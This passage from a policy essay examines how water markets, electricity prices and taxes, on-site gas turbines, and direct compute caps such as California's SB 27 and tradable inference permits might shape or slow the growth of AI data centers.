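Queen Creek, a growing town near Phoenix, depended entirely on groundwater, and Arizona's rules barred it from draining the aquifer to grow (Hunter, *From Cibola to Queen Creek*, 2023). In December 2018 it agreed to buy Colorado River water from a farm in Cibola, more than a hundred miles away. The farm had the right to divert up to 2,913 acre-feet a year (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2024). The town would pay about $21 million for permanent rights to 2,033 acre-feet a year (Axios, *Feds clear way for Queen Creek to buy Colorado River water*, 2022).

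The seller was connected to Greenstone, an investment company that had bought nearly 500 acres in Cibola a few years earlier. It made a profit of about $14 million, according to Fronteras Desk's *A company made millions selling farmland water rights to Queen Creek*. The rest of Cibola lost a farm's worth of irrigation and received no share of the price.

The deal needed approval from the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river, and the water did not start moving until July 2023. Three rural counties sued because the bureau had skipped a full environmental study. In February 2024 a judge agreed with them, calling the bureau's decision "arbitrary and capricious". Parker Live's *Judge puts brakes on water transfer from rural La Paz County* (2024) quotes the judge's concern that the sale might set a precedent for others and contribute to the growth of Queen Creek.

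In August the judge reinstated the sale contracts (Rodriguez 2024, *Judge Reconsiders Stop To Colo. River Transfer Without EIS*). As in Kern County, the opponents won an argument about the environmental review, but the buyer kept the water.

### The types of failure

The cases contain six kinds of failure, and only some of them increase the amount of water that people take.

| Failure | Where it happened | Effect on total water use |
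|---|---|---|
| Limit set too high | Murray-Darling plan of 2012 | Raises it |
| Missing meters | Barwon-Darling | Raises it |
| Concentrated ownership | Chile's hydroelectric rights, Kern Water Bank | Can lower it, if owners leave water unused |
| Thin trade | Arizona, where one sale took almost five years | Little, but water stays in less valuable uses |
| Harm to third parties | Cibola, small farmers in Chile, congested Australian rivers | Raises it if the buyer uses up water that once drained back to the river |
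| Bargaining over the first allocation | Chile in 1981, Kern County in 1994 | Raises it later, if owners block a lower limit |

A limit that is too high also makes the price too low, even if trading works well. If a government issues 20 percent too many rights, and users respond to price as Hagerty's California water districts do, the price will be about 23 percent too low.

The first allocation can make that mistake hard to correct. Rights in New South Wales were worth up to A$41 billion in 2023, by the Audit Office's figures. An uncompensated 10 percent cut could cost their owners about A$4 billion, which would give them good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against it. A government can avoid that fight by buying rights back, but at the average price of permanent rights in 2024–25, the 450 gigaliters for the Murray-Darling would cost nearly A$1.8 billion. That money would go to people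 whose rights often began as cheap or free licenses. Chile's 30-year terms are a better design for new rights, because the state can reconsider them without buying them back.

### When data centers ask for water

A data center company could buy water as Queen Creek did. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site consumes 876 megaliters a year, or about 710 acre-feet. At Queen Creek's price, a permanent right to that much water each year would cost $7.3 million, less than a day and a half of chip rental. With 7 percent annual interest on the purchase and $2 per cubic meter for treatment and delivery, the total would be about $2.60 per cubic meter, far below the $6 at which dry cooling becomes cheaper.

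The obstacle is the wait of almost five years, during which a rival could build several data centers. Because so little water is traded, companies have a reason to ask a city utility for it instead. The company and local officials then bargain over who gets the water, often in private.

In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials agreed to keep Google's water use confidential, and local reporters obtained the figures only after a legal fight. *Navigating AI's Thirst in a Water-Scarce World* (Hajonides, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google was using a quarter of all the water in the city, nearly triple its use several years earlier, and that two more data centers were planned. Unlike in the Barwon-Darling, where meters were missing, the city had the figures. But because they were secret, residents couldn't judge whether Google was paying enough or whether the city could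 spare the water for more data centers. Secret electricity contracts cause the same problem.

Companies say their water-use figures are trade secrets. In *AI Data Centers Threaten Global Water Security*, Sharma (2024) objects that the companies have not explained why. A rival could perhaps use the figures to estimate how much computing a site does, though the estimate would be poor unless the rival knew how the site was cooled.

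Secrecy around data centers is common. Sharma writes that local utilities and elected officials, encouraged by tax subsidies, sign confidentiality agreements with data center companies. *New Hippos at the Water Hole* (Davis 2025) cites a report that many data centers don't monitor their own water use, apparently because they see no business reason to. Since 2024 the European Union has required operators to report their water use to a central database.

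Residents near a planned Google data center in Santiago had no part in any water deal, but they could object under environmental law. In 2024 a court required Google to revise its application and rethink its water-intensive cooling because of the long drought. Google later said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Chile's water market would not have given the residents this chance, because only the buyer and seller have to agree to a sale. A high water price would probably have had the same effect on the design.

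Opposition to data centers elsewhere has had mixed results. Sharma reports that the Dutch government withdrew zoning permission for Meta's planned data centers in Zeewolde, where residents feared for the groundwater. Uruguay allowed a Google data center during its worst drought in 74 years, despite mass protests.

These disputes are a biased sample, because a company that chooses dry cooling or a wet region rarely makes the news. Hajonides and colleagues estimate that 45 percent of the world's data centers are in river basins where water is at high risk of running short. But the estimate gives every data center equal weight, whether it evaporates no water or millions of liters a day.

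### Whether open access did worse

Defenders of water markets can reply that the usual alternative is worse: open access, where anyone may take water without limit or payment. Suppose ten farms share an aquifer, and each can earn an extra $50 by pumping one more unit. Each extra unit lowers the water table and raises pumping costs by $10 for every farm. A farm that pumps the extra unit gains $50 and bears only $10 of the cost, so all ten do it. Each then earns $50 more but pays $100 more for pumping, which leaves it $50 worse off.

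The Mojave Desert study is evidence of this kind of loss. The Murray-Darling's history also supports the defense of water markets. The South Australian Government's report blames decades of reckless overallocation by the states for damage that became obvious in the early 1980s, when the mouth of the Murray closed. Farmers had not yet begun trading water widely, so the market did not cause that damage. The state government harshly criticizes the 2012 Basin Plan but considers it "better than no Basin Plan at all".

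The defense is weaker for Chile than for Kern County, where the alternative was a state-owned water bank that California might never have finished. From 1967 until the military government's code, Chilean water rights were concessions that the state could take back, so the alternative to permanent private rights was public control, which carried its own risk of favoritism.

The defense of water markets most strongly supports limiting use, because open access sets no limit. The gains Rafey found from trade itself were modest, and most of the political failures concerned who received the rights and how many there were. A government could limit pumping and charge users by the cubic meter without giving anyone a permanent right to sell.

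Many places where data centers might be built have no water market and no limit on water use. Davis writes that surface water in the American West mostly belongs to existing users, so newcomers increasingly turn to groundwater, which the law often gives to whoever pumps it first. The right to pump usually comes with the land above the aquifer, generally with no cap on the amount and no charge for the water itself. A company that buys such land can drill its own well and avoid the town's water price, however high it is.

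## Moving, self-supply and other ways round a resource price

A company can use a private well to get round a town's water price. It can get round a high electricity price by building where power is cheaper, running its own generators or getting more computing from each kilowatt-hour. It can also pay to connect to the grid sooner.

### Where Bitcoin miners went

Bitcoin mining is the closest test of how readily computing moves, because electricity is most of its running cost. Miners' machines make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a puzzle, and the first miner to find it earns new bitcoins. Electricity is over 80 percent of miners' cash operating costs, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, and around half of their total expenses, according to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024).

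In June 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that the network's computing power fell by 38 percent that month. It reached its low on June 27, at 57 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, or EH/s. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the network had almost returned to its old level by December 21, at 194 EH/s, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

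| Share of the world's mining | Spring 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Whole network | 161 EH/s | 121 EH/s | 188 EH/s |

China's spring figure is for May and comes from *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). The other spring shares are for the end of April. Each network total is one country's computing power divided by its share.

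China's reported share of zero in August is doubtful, because it jumped to 22 percent in September, faster than anyone could have built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had never stopped and had disguised their locations with foreign internet connections. The crash and recovery in total mining on the network were real, since that total does not depend on where miners say they are. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) reports that China still had 14 percent of the world's mining in late 2025.

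So a ban in the country with the largest share of the industry set the world total back by about six months. The recovery was quick partly because the Bitcoin network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines are running. When 38 percent of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine earned about 60 percent more. AI has a weaker version of this effect, since losing some chips raises the rent on the others.

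Kazakhstan, one of the places that took in the miners, suffered repeated power cuts in late 2021, and its government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites. Moving could also make pollution worse. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* estimates that a ban in some individual Chinese provinces would increase the network's worldwide emissions.

### What a higher rate did in Chelan County

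Chelan County, in Washington State, charged cryptocurrency miners more for electricity instead of banning them. Its cheap hydropower and fast internet had attracted miners, who from about 2016 asked for connections that might have doubled the county's electricity demand or multiplied it several times. In December 2018 the local utility adopted a special rate that charged miners market prices for power and required them to pay for new lines in advance. A news report in the files of Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie (2020), puts the new rates at about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for miners working from home and just over 6 cents for commercial ones, roughly double the regular rates.

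By January 2022 the county had less than 9 megawatts of mining, according to Wright's *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations* (2022). Wright, a former head of the utility, believes the rate made the county unattractive to miners. But the price of Bitcoin had also collapsed during 2018, the utility had twice stopped connecting miners, and a 2019 state law on clean energy had made hydropower more valuable to other buyers.

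Some miners moved only a short distance. In 2016, while the utility was preparing an earlier rate increase and had paused large connections, new mining sites opened across the Columbia River, where other utilities supply the power (Northwest News Network's *Chelan County Utility Hikes Rates To Check Cryptocurrency Server Farms* (2016)).

The utility later put data centers in the miners' rate class. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Changes Rates For Bitcoin Miners and Data Centers* reports that their rate will rise substantially once their combined use reaches 10 megawatts. But an increase like the one miners faced, about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, would add only 3.3 cents to the $2.40 hourly rent of an H100.

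### Why AI companies are slower to move

Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour adds half a percent to the rent of an H100, but it would raise cryptocurrency miners' costs much more. The miners Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax would increase that by a quarter and their total costs by about 12 percent, which could eliminate the profit of many.

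Mining machines are also much easier to move than frontier training hardware. Each is about the size of a shoebox, and Wright describes miners setting up in shipping containers, vacant shops and an apartment. A frontier training site needs many thousands of chips connected by a fast network, with heavy cooling and a large power supply. If moving an H100 left it idle for three months, the owner would lose about $5,300 in rent. Avoiding Virginia's tax would save 1.2 cents an hour, so recovering that loss would take 50 years. Avoiding the 73-cent tax meant to cut compute by a quarter would recover it in nine months.

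AI companies are therefore likely to keep their existing sites and build new ones elsewhere. A low tax would have little effect on where they build, because a month's delay costs about $1,750 in rent per H100, as much as 16 years of Virginia's tax. A company would normally choose the place that could supply power first. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on power or water may lead companies to shop for the lowest rate or move computing offshore. That is plausible for a tax high enough to slow AI, but much less so for any tax a legislature has passed.

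### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore stopped allowing new data centers in 2019 because of concerns about energy use and carbon emissions, and lifted the pause in 2022 with new environmental requirements, according to Chow, Lai and Liu, who are studying the industry there. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, then became one of the fastest-growing data center markets in Asia. By February 2024 it had more than 1,500 megawatts of capacity, including early-stage plans as well as working sites, and most of it had been added in the previous three years, according to the market tracker DC Byte (2024).

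The timing and location suggest that the pause pushed companies over the border, and DC Byte says that it did. But it probably doesn't account for all of Johor's growth. Singapore had been adding about 150 megawatts a year (iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*). At that pace, a three-year pause would have prevented about 450 megawatts, less than a third of Johor's total. The property consultancy Knight Frank (2023) attributes Malaysia's growth to the pause, demand for cloud computing and government initiatives. *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, from the law firm Mallesons, also cites economic incentives and says that large technology companies have invested $23.3 billion in Malaysia.

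The spillover may have been larger than 450 megawatts, since without the pause companies might have built faster in Singapore than they had before. In 2026 Singapore provisionally awarded 200 megawatts of new capacity, far less than companies had applied for, and the ratings agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor (BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)). Nobody has measured how much of Johor's capacity would exist if Singapore had never paused. Because Singapore used a limit, even companies willing to pay a high price could not build there, whereas a price would have kept those with the strongest reasons to be there.

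### Cheap power abroad

Subsidized power is worth little to a company with good chips, although Ostrovsky reports that AI companies warn the United States could lose the AI race with China because of energy. If China paid half of a power price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company would save 3.3 cents per H100-hour, or 1.4 percent of the rent, and free power would save only 6.6 cents.

The subsidy would matter more to a company that could not buy the best chips. If its chips used three times as much power for the same computing, halving its power bill would save it almost 10 cents for each H100-hour of equivalent computing. The subsidy would help make up for poor chips, but it would not get the company more of them.

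An American tax of 73 cents per kilowatt-hour would create a price gap 12 times as large as the savings from free power abroad. A government that wanted to slow AI with a power tax should therefore worry less about other countries' subsidies than about their lack of a similar tax.

### Power plants at the data center

A company can also stay where it is and stop buying from the grid. xAI brought its first Memphis data center, a 140-megawatt site, online in 122 days, although the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to cover the rest, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Many companies have since announced similar plans, but few have carried them out.

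In mid-2026, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 American data centers planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. Only about 2 gigawatts was running, three-quarters of it xAI's. A wider count by Martos (2026) of Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, found 189 gigawatts of gas plants planned for data centers, with 16.9 gigawatts under construction. Orders are a better sign of intent than announcements, and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders.

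Companies are rushing to on-site power to save time. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Gas turbines and engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed, so a 100-megawatt data center would earn the price of its own power plant in eight or nine weeks. Pandey and colleagues say that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, and companies buy it anyway.

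Equipment supply limits developers who want to generate their own power. Buyers of the largest and most efficient turbines may have to wait until the early 2030s. Smaller turbines adapted from jet engines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, and piston engines take 15 to 24. xAI avoided the wait by renting truck-mounted turbines. Other developers have ordered refurbished Boeing 747 engines, and one placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

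Permits cause delays too. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use, and a New Jersey site that is supposed to supply Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit for its gas plant.

Charges on grid customers may also encourage companies to generate their own power. Ohio has more on-site capacity under construction than any other state, and Thomas sees this as partly a response to AEP Ohio, including its minimum payments. But the wait for grid power probably mattered more than the price. AEP Ohio had stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023, more than two years before the tariff took effect, and the state has since created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants.

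Most of these companies do not intend to stay off the grid permanently. Meta plans to run its El Paso data center on its own gas generators for five years and may then connect it to the grid. Generators can serve as backup once a site is connected, so a tax that applied only to grid power would give owners a reason to keep running them.

### The exhaust from Colossus 2

On-site generation replaces strain on the grid with air pollution. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its gas turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues say xAI chose a site on the border to improve its chances of getting a permit quickly, and Mississippi acted faster. The state's regulators exempted the turbines from air permits as temporary and mobile because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months.

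Using satellite data, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers of the turbines was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than on the same days and hours in the previous two years. This was the most unusual increase in any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines, and it spread with the wind. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Three-quarters of them are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, which did not authorize the turbines. The nearest recently active government monitor for the gas is 25 kilometers away.

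Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, worth $49 million, with more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. The true harm could be several times larger. Their engineering estimate for emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that includes nitrogen dioxide, is 216 kilograms an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, calculated 870 kilograms an hour from satellite data after February 2026, about 19 times what the permit for the site's permanent turbines allows. Satellite methods usually underestimate emissions from large power plants, so Gauld and colleagues multiplied their figure by 1.78 to match measurements at seven plants. Without that correction, it would still be more than twice the engineering estimate. If the satellite figure is right, and deaths rise in proportion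 to emissions, the turbines cause about 18 early deaths a year.

A charge equal to this harm would not slow AI, but it could lead to cleaner exhaust. On Qiang and colleagues' figures, the turbines do about 1 cent of damage per kilowatt-hour generated, or about 4 cents at the satellite emission rate. Turbines without a pollution control called selective catalytic reduction produce 98 percent of the emissions. Fitting it to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. Over a single temporary stay, however, it costs more than the damage it prevents, so a rule or charge would have to keep applying to each turbine as it moves between sites.

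The courts may close the exemption. In late October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the civil rights organization NAACP and ruled that the turbines did not qualify as "mobile sources" (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or up to $3.4 million a day if each of the 27 turbines in its complaint counts as one violation. Those turbines can generate 495 megawatts, enough to earn about $15 million a day by Pandey and colleagues' estimate, so running them could pay even with that penalty.

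### Getting more from each kilowatt-hour

A high power price gives companies a reason to buy efficient chips and improve their software, but these changes may not reduce the electricity they use. Greater efficiency makes computing cheaper, so customers want more of it, which economists call the rebound effect.

Suppose a new generation of chips does 40 percent more computing for the same electricity and the same money. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is -1, customers buy 40 percent more compute and electricity use does not change. At -2, they buy 96 percent more and electricity use rises by 40 percent. Efficiency saves power only if the elasticity is weaker than -1. At -0.5, compute rises by 18 percent and electricity use falls by 15 percent. Compute grows in all three cases, which is what matters to a government worried about frontier AI.

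If the chips saved electricity but cost just as much per operation, the rebound would be tiny, because power is a small part of the cost. The exception is a site that can't get a bigger grid connection, where every gain in efficiency becomes extra compute.

The evidence from AI is consistent with a large rebound but does not prove one. Ostrovsky reports that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings from better hardware and software. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, but much of that growth came from better models and would have happened without any saving in power. Bitcoin is a clearer case, because miners compete for a nearly fixed number of coins and use any saving to run more machines. Its electricity use rose 38 percent in the 18 months to December 2025, to an annual rate of about 190 terawatt-hours (The Energy Mag's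 *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*), even as mining machines became more efficient.

Efficiency gains also weaken the effect of an electricity tax. A 73-cent tax adds 80 cents to an hour of H100 computing today. If chips became 40 percent more efficient, it would add 57 cents to the same amount of computing, and after five years of such gains each year, only 15 cents. To keep the tax per operation constant, the government would have to raise the rate by 40 percent every year.

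### Paying to connect sooner

American grid operators mostly handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place in the queue. Developers therefore apply for projects they may never build, and they have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests submitted since 2000. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast track. Bidders would know better than officials how likely their projects were to go ahead, and speculators would drop out.

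AI companies would win many of those auctions. Pandey and colleagues estimate that starting a month earlier is worth about $90 million to a 100-megawatt data center, and few factories or housing developments could match that. The auction would raise money and might clear the queue, but it would put AI companies ahead of everyone else. It would slow them only if the grid operator capped the total capacity on offer and kept to the cap however high the bids went. The cap would then limit their growth, as it does in a water market.

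### Closing the gaps

Self-supply is the simplest gap to close. Virginia's tax already covers the power that data centers generate for themselves. If Tennessee had taxed electricity use, the tax would also have covered Colossus 2, whose chips are in Tennessee and whose turbines are in Mississippi. Officials could check a company's figures against gas pipeline records, as Qiang and colleagues did for the turbines in Southaven. The turbines' exhaust would still need a separate charge.

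Companies move to escape a tax only if another place taxes them less, so common rates would stop this. A federal tax, for example, would remove the reason to leave Virginia for Ohio. Between countries, however, each government gains by staying out of a common rate. If Singapore and Malaysia agreed on one, Indonesia could attract data centers by refusing to join. Some of Singapore's overflow has already gone to the Indonesian island of Batam.

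A border charge would instead make foreign AI companies that sell to domestic users pay the resource price they avoided abroad. Customs officers can weigh imported steel and estimate the energy used to make it, but they can't see how much electricity a data center in Johor used to answer a question from Chicago. The government could assume a standard figure, such as Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a short message to a free chatbot. At 73 cents per kilowatt-hour, the charge would be about a twentieth of a cent per message. But AI agents use far more electricity per task, so a single figure would be wrong for most uses.

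The charge would also apply only to what foreign companies sold in the country. A lab could train a dangerous model abroad and pay nothing until it had American customers. A compute cap has the same problem with foreign sites, though officials might find advanced chips easier to track than electricity because only a few companies make them.

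## Direct limits on AI compute

A company can avoid water and electricity prices by cooling with air or running its own turbines, but neither would help it avoid a direct limit on the number of operations its chips perform. Under Weitzman's rule, a limit is better than a price if the danger rises steeply beyond some amount of compute. Some rules in European and American AI laws already depend on the amount of compute used, but none of these laws caps it.

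### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. American state laws, including California's SB 53, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for a recent frontier model. These laws do not cap the size of the models that a developer may train if it carries out its duties.

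Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. But they consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. A cap relies on the proxy much more heavily, because compute alone would determine whether a company could train the model at all.

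Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided developers can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. A regulator could likewise relax a cap that proved unnecessary.

### What a limit could cover

The simplest limit is a cap on the compute used in any single training run. But the final training run takes only a minor part of a lab's research compute, so a company could still continue all its experiments and train as many smaller models as it liked.

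A limit on a company's total compute would cover the chips that serve customers as well as the experiments, so a lab in a race could keep its research going by serving fewer customers.

SB 27, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would limit research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. State senator Josh Becker's proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of compute that the largest labs could devote to this research, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The labs would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

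In his blog post on the bill, *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that labs would have to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. A higher electricity price would not protect that spending.

A cap on the share of a lab's compute used for this research lets the amount grow with the lab's total compute. A lab with a million chips and a 30 percent cap may use 300,000 of them for this research. If it buys another million to serve customers, it may use 600,000. In an industry whose compute doubles every year, halving the permitted share delays research compute by one year, after which it grows as fast as before. To stop the growth, the state would have to cut the share by about 16 percent every quarter. Even so, a one-year delay is more than twice as long as the delay the 73-cent electricity tax would cause if it worked as intended.

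The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it has recently loosened the restriction. This is the closest thing to a limit on a whole country's compute, but it limits only what Chinese companies can buy, not what they do with the chips they have.

Under a pause on new data centers, operators could still put better chips in existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. At that rate, replacing all the chips at a site after three years would provide 2.7 times as much compute from the same power supply.

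### Counting operations and checking the count

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 100,000 of them would need more than five weeks to reach 10^26. Chips run below their rated speed in real training, so a regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate a maximum but not the actual total.

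There was no standard method of counting compute when Heim and Koessler wrote. They thought the details of the method mattered little, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a threshold used as a filter, but a company working right up to a cap would gain from every operation it could leave out of the count.

The largest omission could be the work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a model with additional examples. Heim and Koessler would not count this work, because it usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. But they also cite estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. If a law capped only the main run, a company could use a lot of compute in the later stages.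 The EU's approach of counting all the compute used to improve a model before its release would suit a cap better.

Cloud companies could do much of the checking, because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They can report this without revealing how the customer's model works. Irwin and colleagues point out that large cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether a job is training a model or running one.

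Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens in which the cloud company would start with an outside check of the reported number. If that check failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would get full access to the records. A regulator enforcing a cap could similarly assume that any company with poor records had run its chips at full speed.

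This works less well for a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would give the combined company the same duties, so it would be checking itself. SB 27 would instead require independent evaluators to verify the labs' monthly reports on how they divide compute between safety work and advancing capabilities.

Enforcement is easier because few companies make advanced chips. Epoch AI could estimate the power needs of the world's AI chips from the sales of five companies, and a government with access to those companies' order books could trace most chips to their first buyers. Large sites are also hard to hide. Satellites detected the exhaust from xAI's turbines in Southaven, and heavy electricity use can reveal sites without turbines.

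The number of governments involved is also small. Irwin and colleagues note that a handful of countries hold most of the advanced chips, and the leading developers they name are American or Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most frontier AI, although each country would gain by cheating. By counting chips, inspectors could calculate the most compute either country could have used, which is enough to check a limit on a national total. Checking a cap on research is harder, because inspectors would also have to know what the chips were used for.

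### Permits for running AI models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits to make companies run AI models more efficiently, rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Greater efficiency would reduce emissions and help smaller companies and universities compete. Each year a government body would give large AI companies free allowances, measured in units of power. Companies could use, sell or save them, and would pay a heavy penalty for using more than they held. Bornstein and Bedi exclude training because they think a limit on all AI development would be unrealistic and would damage research.

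They adapt the allotment formula from carbon markets:

Allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs to run its models. The benchmark is the power a fairly efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward clean electricity or lower it to punish violations.

Suppose two companies each have an output of 100 units and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so each receives 100 allowances. The first needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, so it can produce 125 units, or produce 100 and sell its 20 spare allowances. The second needs 1.25 per unit, so it can produce only 80 units unless it buys more.

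How much this limits compute depends on which year's output the regulator uses. If the regulator uses the current year's, a company that doubles its operations also doubles its allowances, so the system limits the power used per operation but not the number of operations. If the regulator instead averages the past two years, a company that ran 50 units and then 100 would receive allowances for 75, even if it had planned to run 200 in the coming year. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU carbon market's two-year average as an example, but the proposal leaves the choice of years open.

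Their proof concerns one company deciding how many operations, x, to run in a year. More operations improve performance, though by less and less, and each costs a fixed amount, a. The company does best by choosing:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here k describes how quickly the benefit of extra operations shrinks. When allowances are tradable, each operation uses up an allowance the company could have sold at price b, so a + b replaces a in the formula and x falls. If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company runs 10 units without the system and about 7 with an allowance price of 0.01.

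A tax of b on each operation would have the same effect. The number of free allowances changes the company's profit but not its best choice. Bornstein and Bedi take the permit price as given rather than working out what it would be once all the companies traded, so the proof does not show how far total compute would fall.

The proof also covers only one year. Under a two-year average, operations this year earn free allowances in each of the next two years. With interest at 7 percent, a company that just meets the benchmark would recover about 90 percent of the permit price through these allowances. In the example, it would run about 9.6 units instead of 7, unless the permit price rose.

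The system could even backfire for a government worried about frontier models. A company short of allowances could move its idle chips from serving customers to training, though it would lose some of the revenue that pays for training. Bornstein and Bedi argue that more competition would make advanced AI safer, because a few companies would no longer control it. But a regulator would then have more companies to watch.

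### Getting more from the same compute

Better training methods allow a company to build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If they halve the compute required each year, then after three years a ceiling of 10^26 operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^26 today.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected better methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and capability. Adjusting the compute count for these improvements gives what they call effective compute, which would track risk more closely but is much harder to measure.

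A limit on compute may encourage developers to find better methods. Bornstein and Bedi credit the American chip restrictions with pushing DeepSeek and other Chinese developers toward efficient designs, and consider DeepSeek's models comparable to frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They present this as good news, but such gains could weaken the limit for a government that wants to slow AI.

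The best reply is that AI labs need compute to find better methods. Experiments use much of their compute, so a limit on research compute would slow the search, but a ceiling on the compute for a single training run would not. Regulators could also lower a ceiling as methods improved, though they would have to estimate the improvement from evidence that the labs mostly keep private.

Running a model can also add capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally do better with more compute per answer. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average chatbot exchange takes about 8 × 10^14 operations and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion a day. Over a year, that comes to about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times as many as a frontier training run. A company that used even part of that capacity to run AI researchers could make progress without a large training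 run. SB 27's waiting period would partly address this by delaying the use of new models in the lab's own research. A cap on all use of AI models would cover more, but much of the burden would fall on ordinary customers.

A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. Fifty sites with 1,000 A100s each could perform 10^26 operations in about ten and a half weeks at full speed, and none would be large enough to stand out. A legal limit can still apply if it counts all the compute that goes into one model, wherever the chips are. The run would be hard to detect, however, because each cloud company would see only its own part. Cloud companies would have to report to one regulator that could add up the figures. Splitting a run would probably also slow training, because frontier training depends on fast connections between chips, and connections between distant sites are slower.

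### Who a limit would protect

Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off, because the main restrictions apply only to frontier labs. He expects critics to claim instead that the bills protect the largest companies from competition, a common objection to AI regulation. His view seems right for a cap on the leaders' research, which would give smaller rivals a chance to catch up. Some employees of the affected companies support the bills, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, worries about using shares of compute as the measure.

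Tradable permits are more likely to protect incumbents. Some carbon markets allot permits in proportion to past emissions, which economists call grandfathering, and an AI market that did the same would give most of the permits to today's largest companies. Bornstein and Bedi's formula would also give a company like OpenAI far more permits than a startup, because it runs far more operations. They consider this fair, since equal shares would force OpenAI to turn away users. A startup that wanted to grow quickly would have to buy permits, possibly from a competitor, which might prefer to keep them, as Chile's power companies kept water rights that rivals needed. Auctioning the permits, or making them expire after a year, would reduce this problem.

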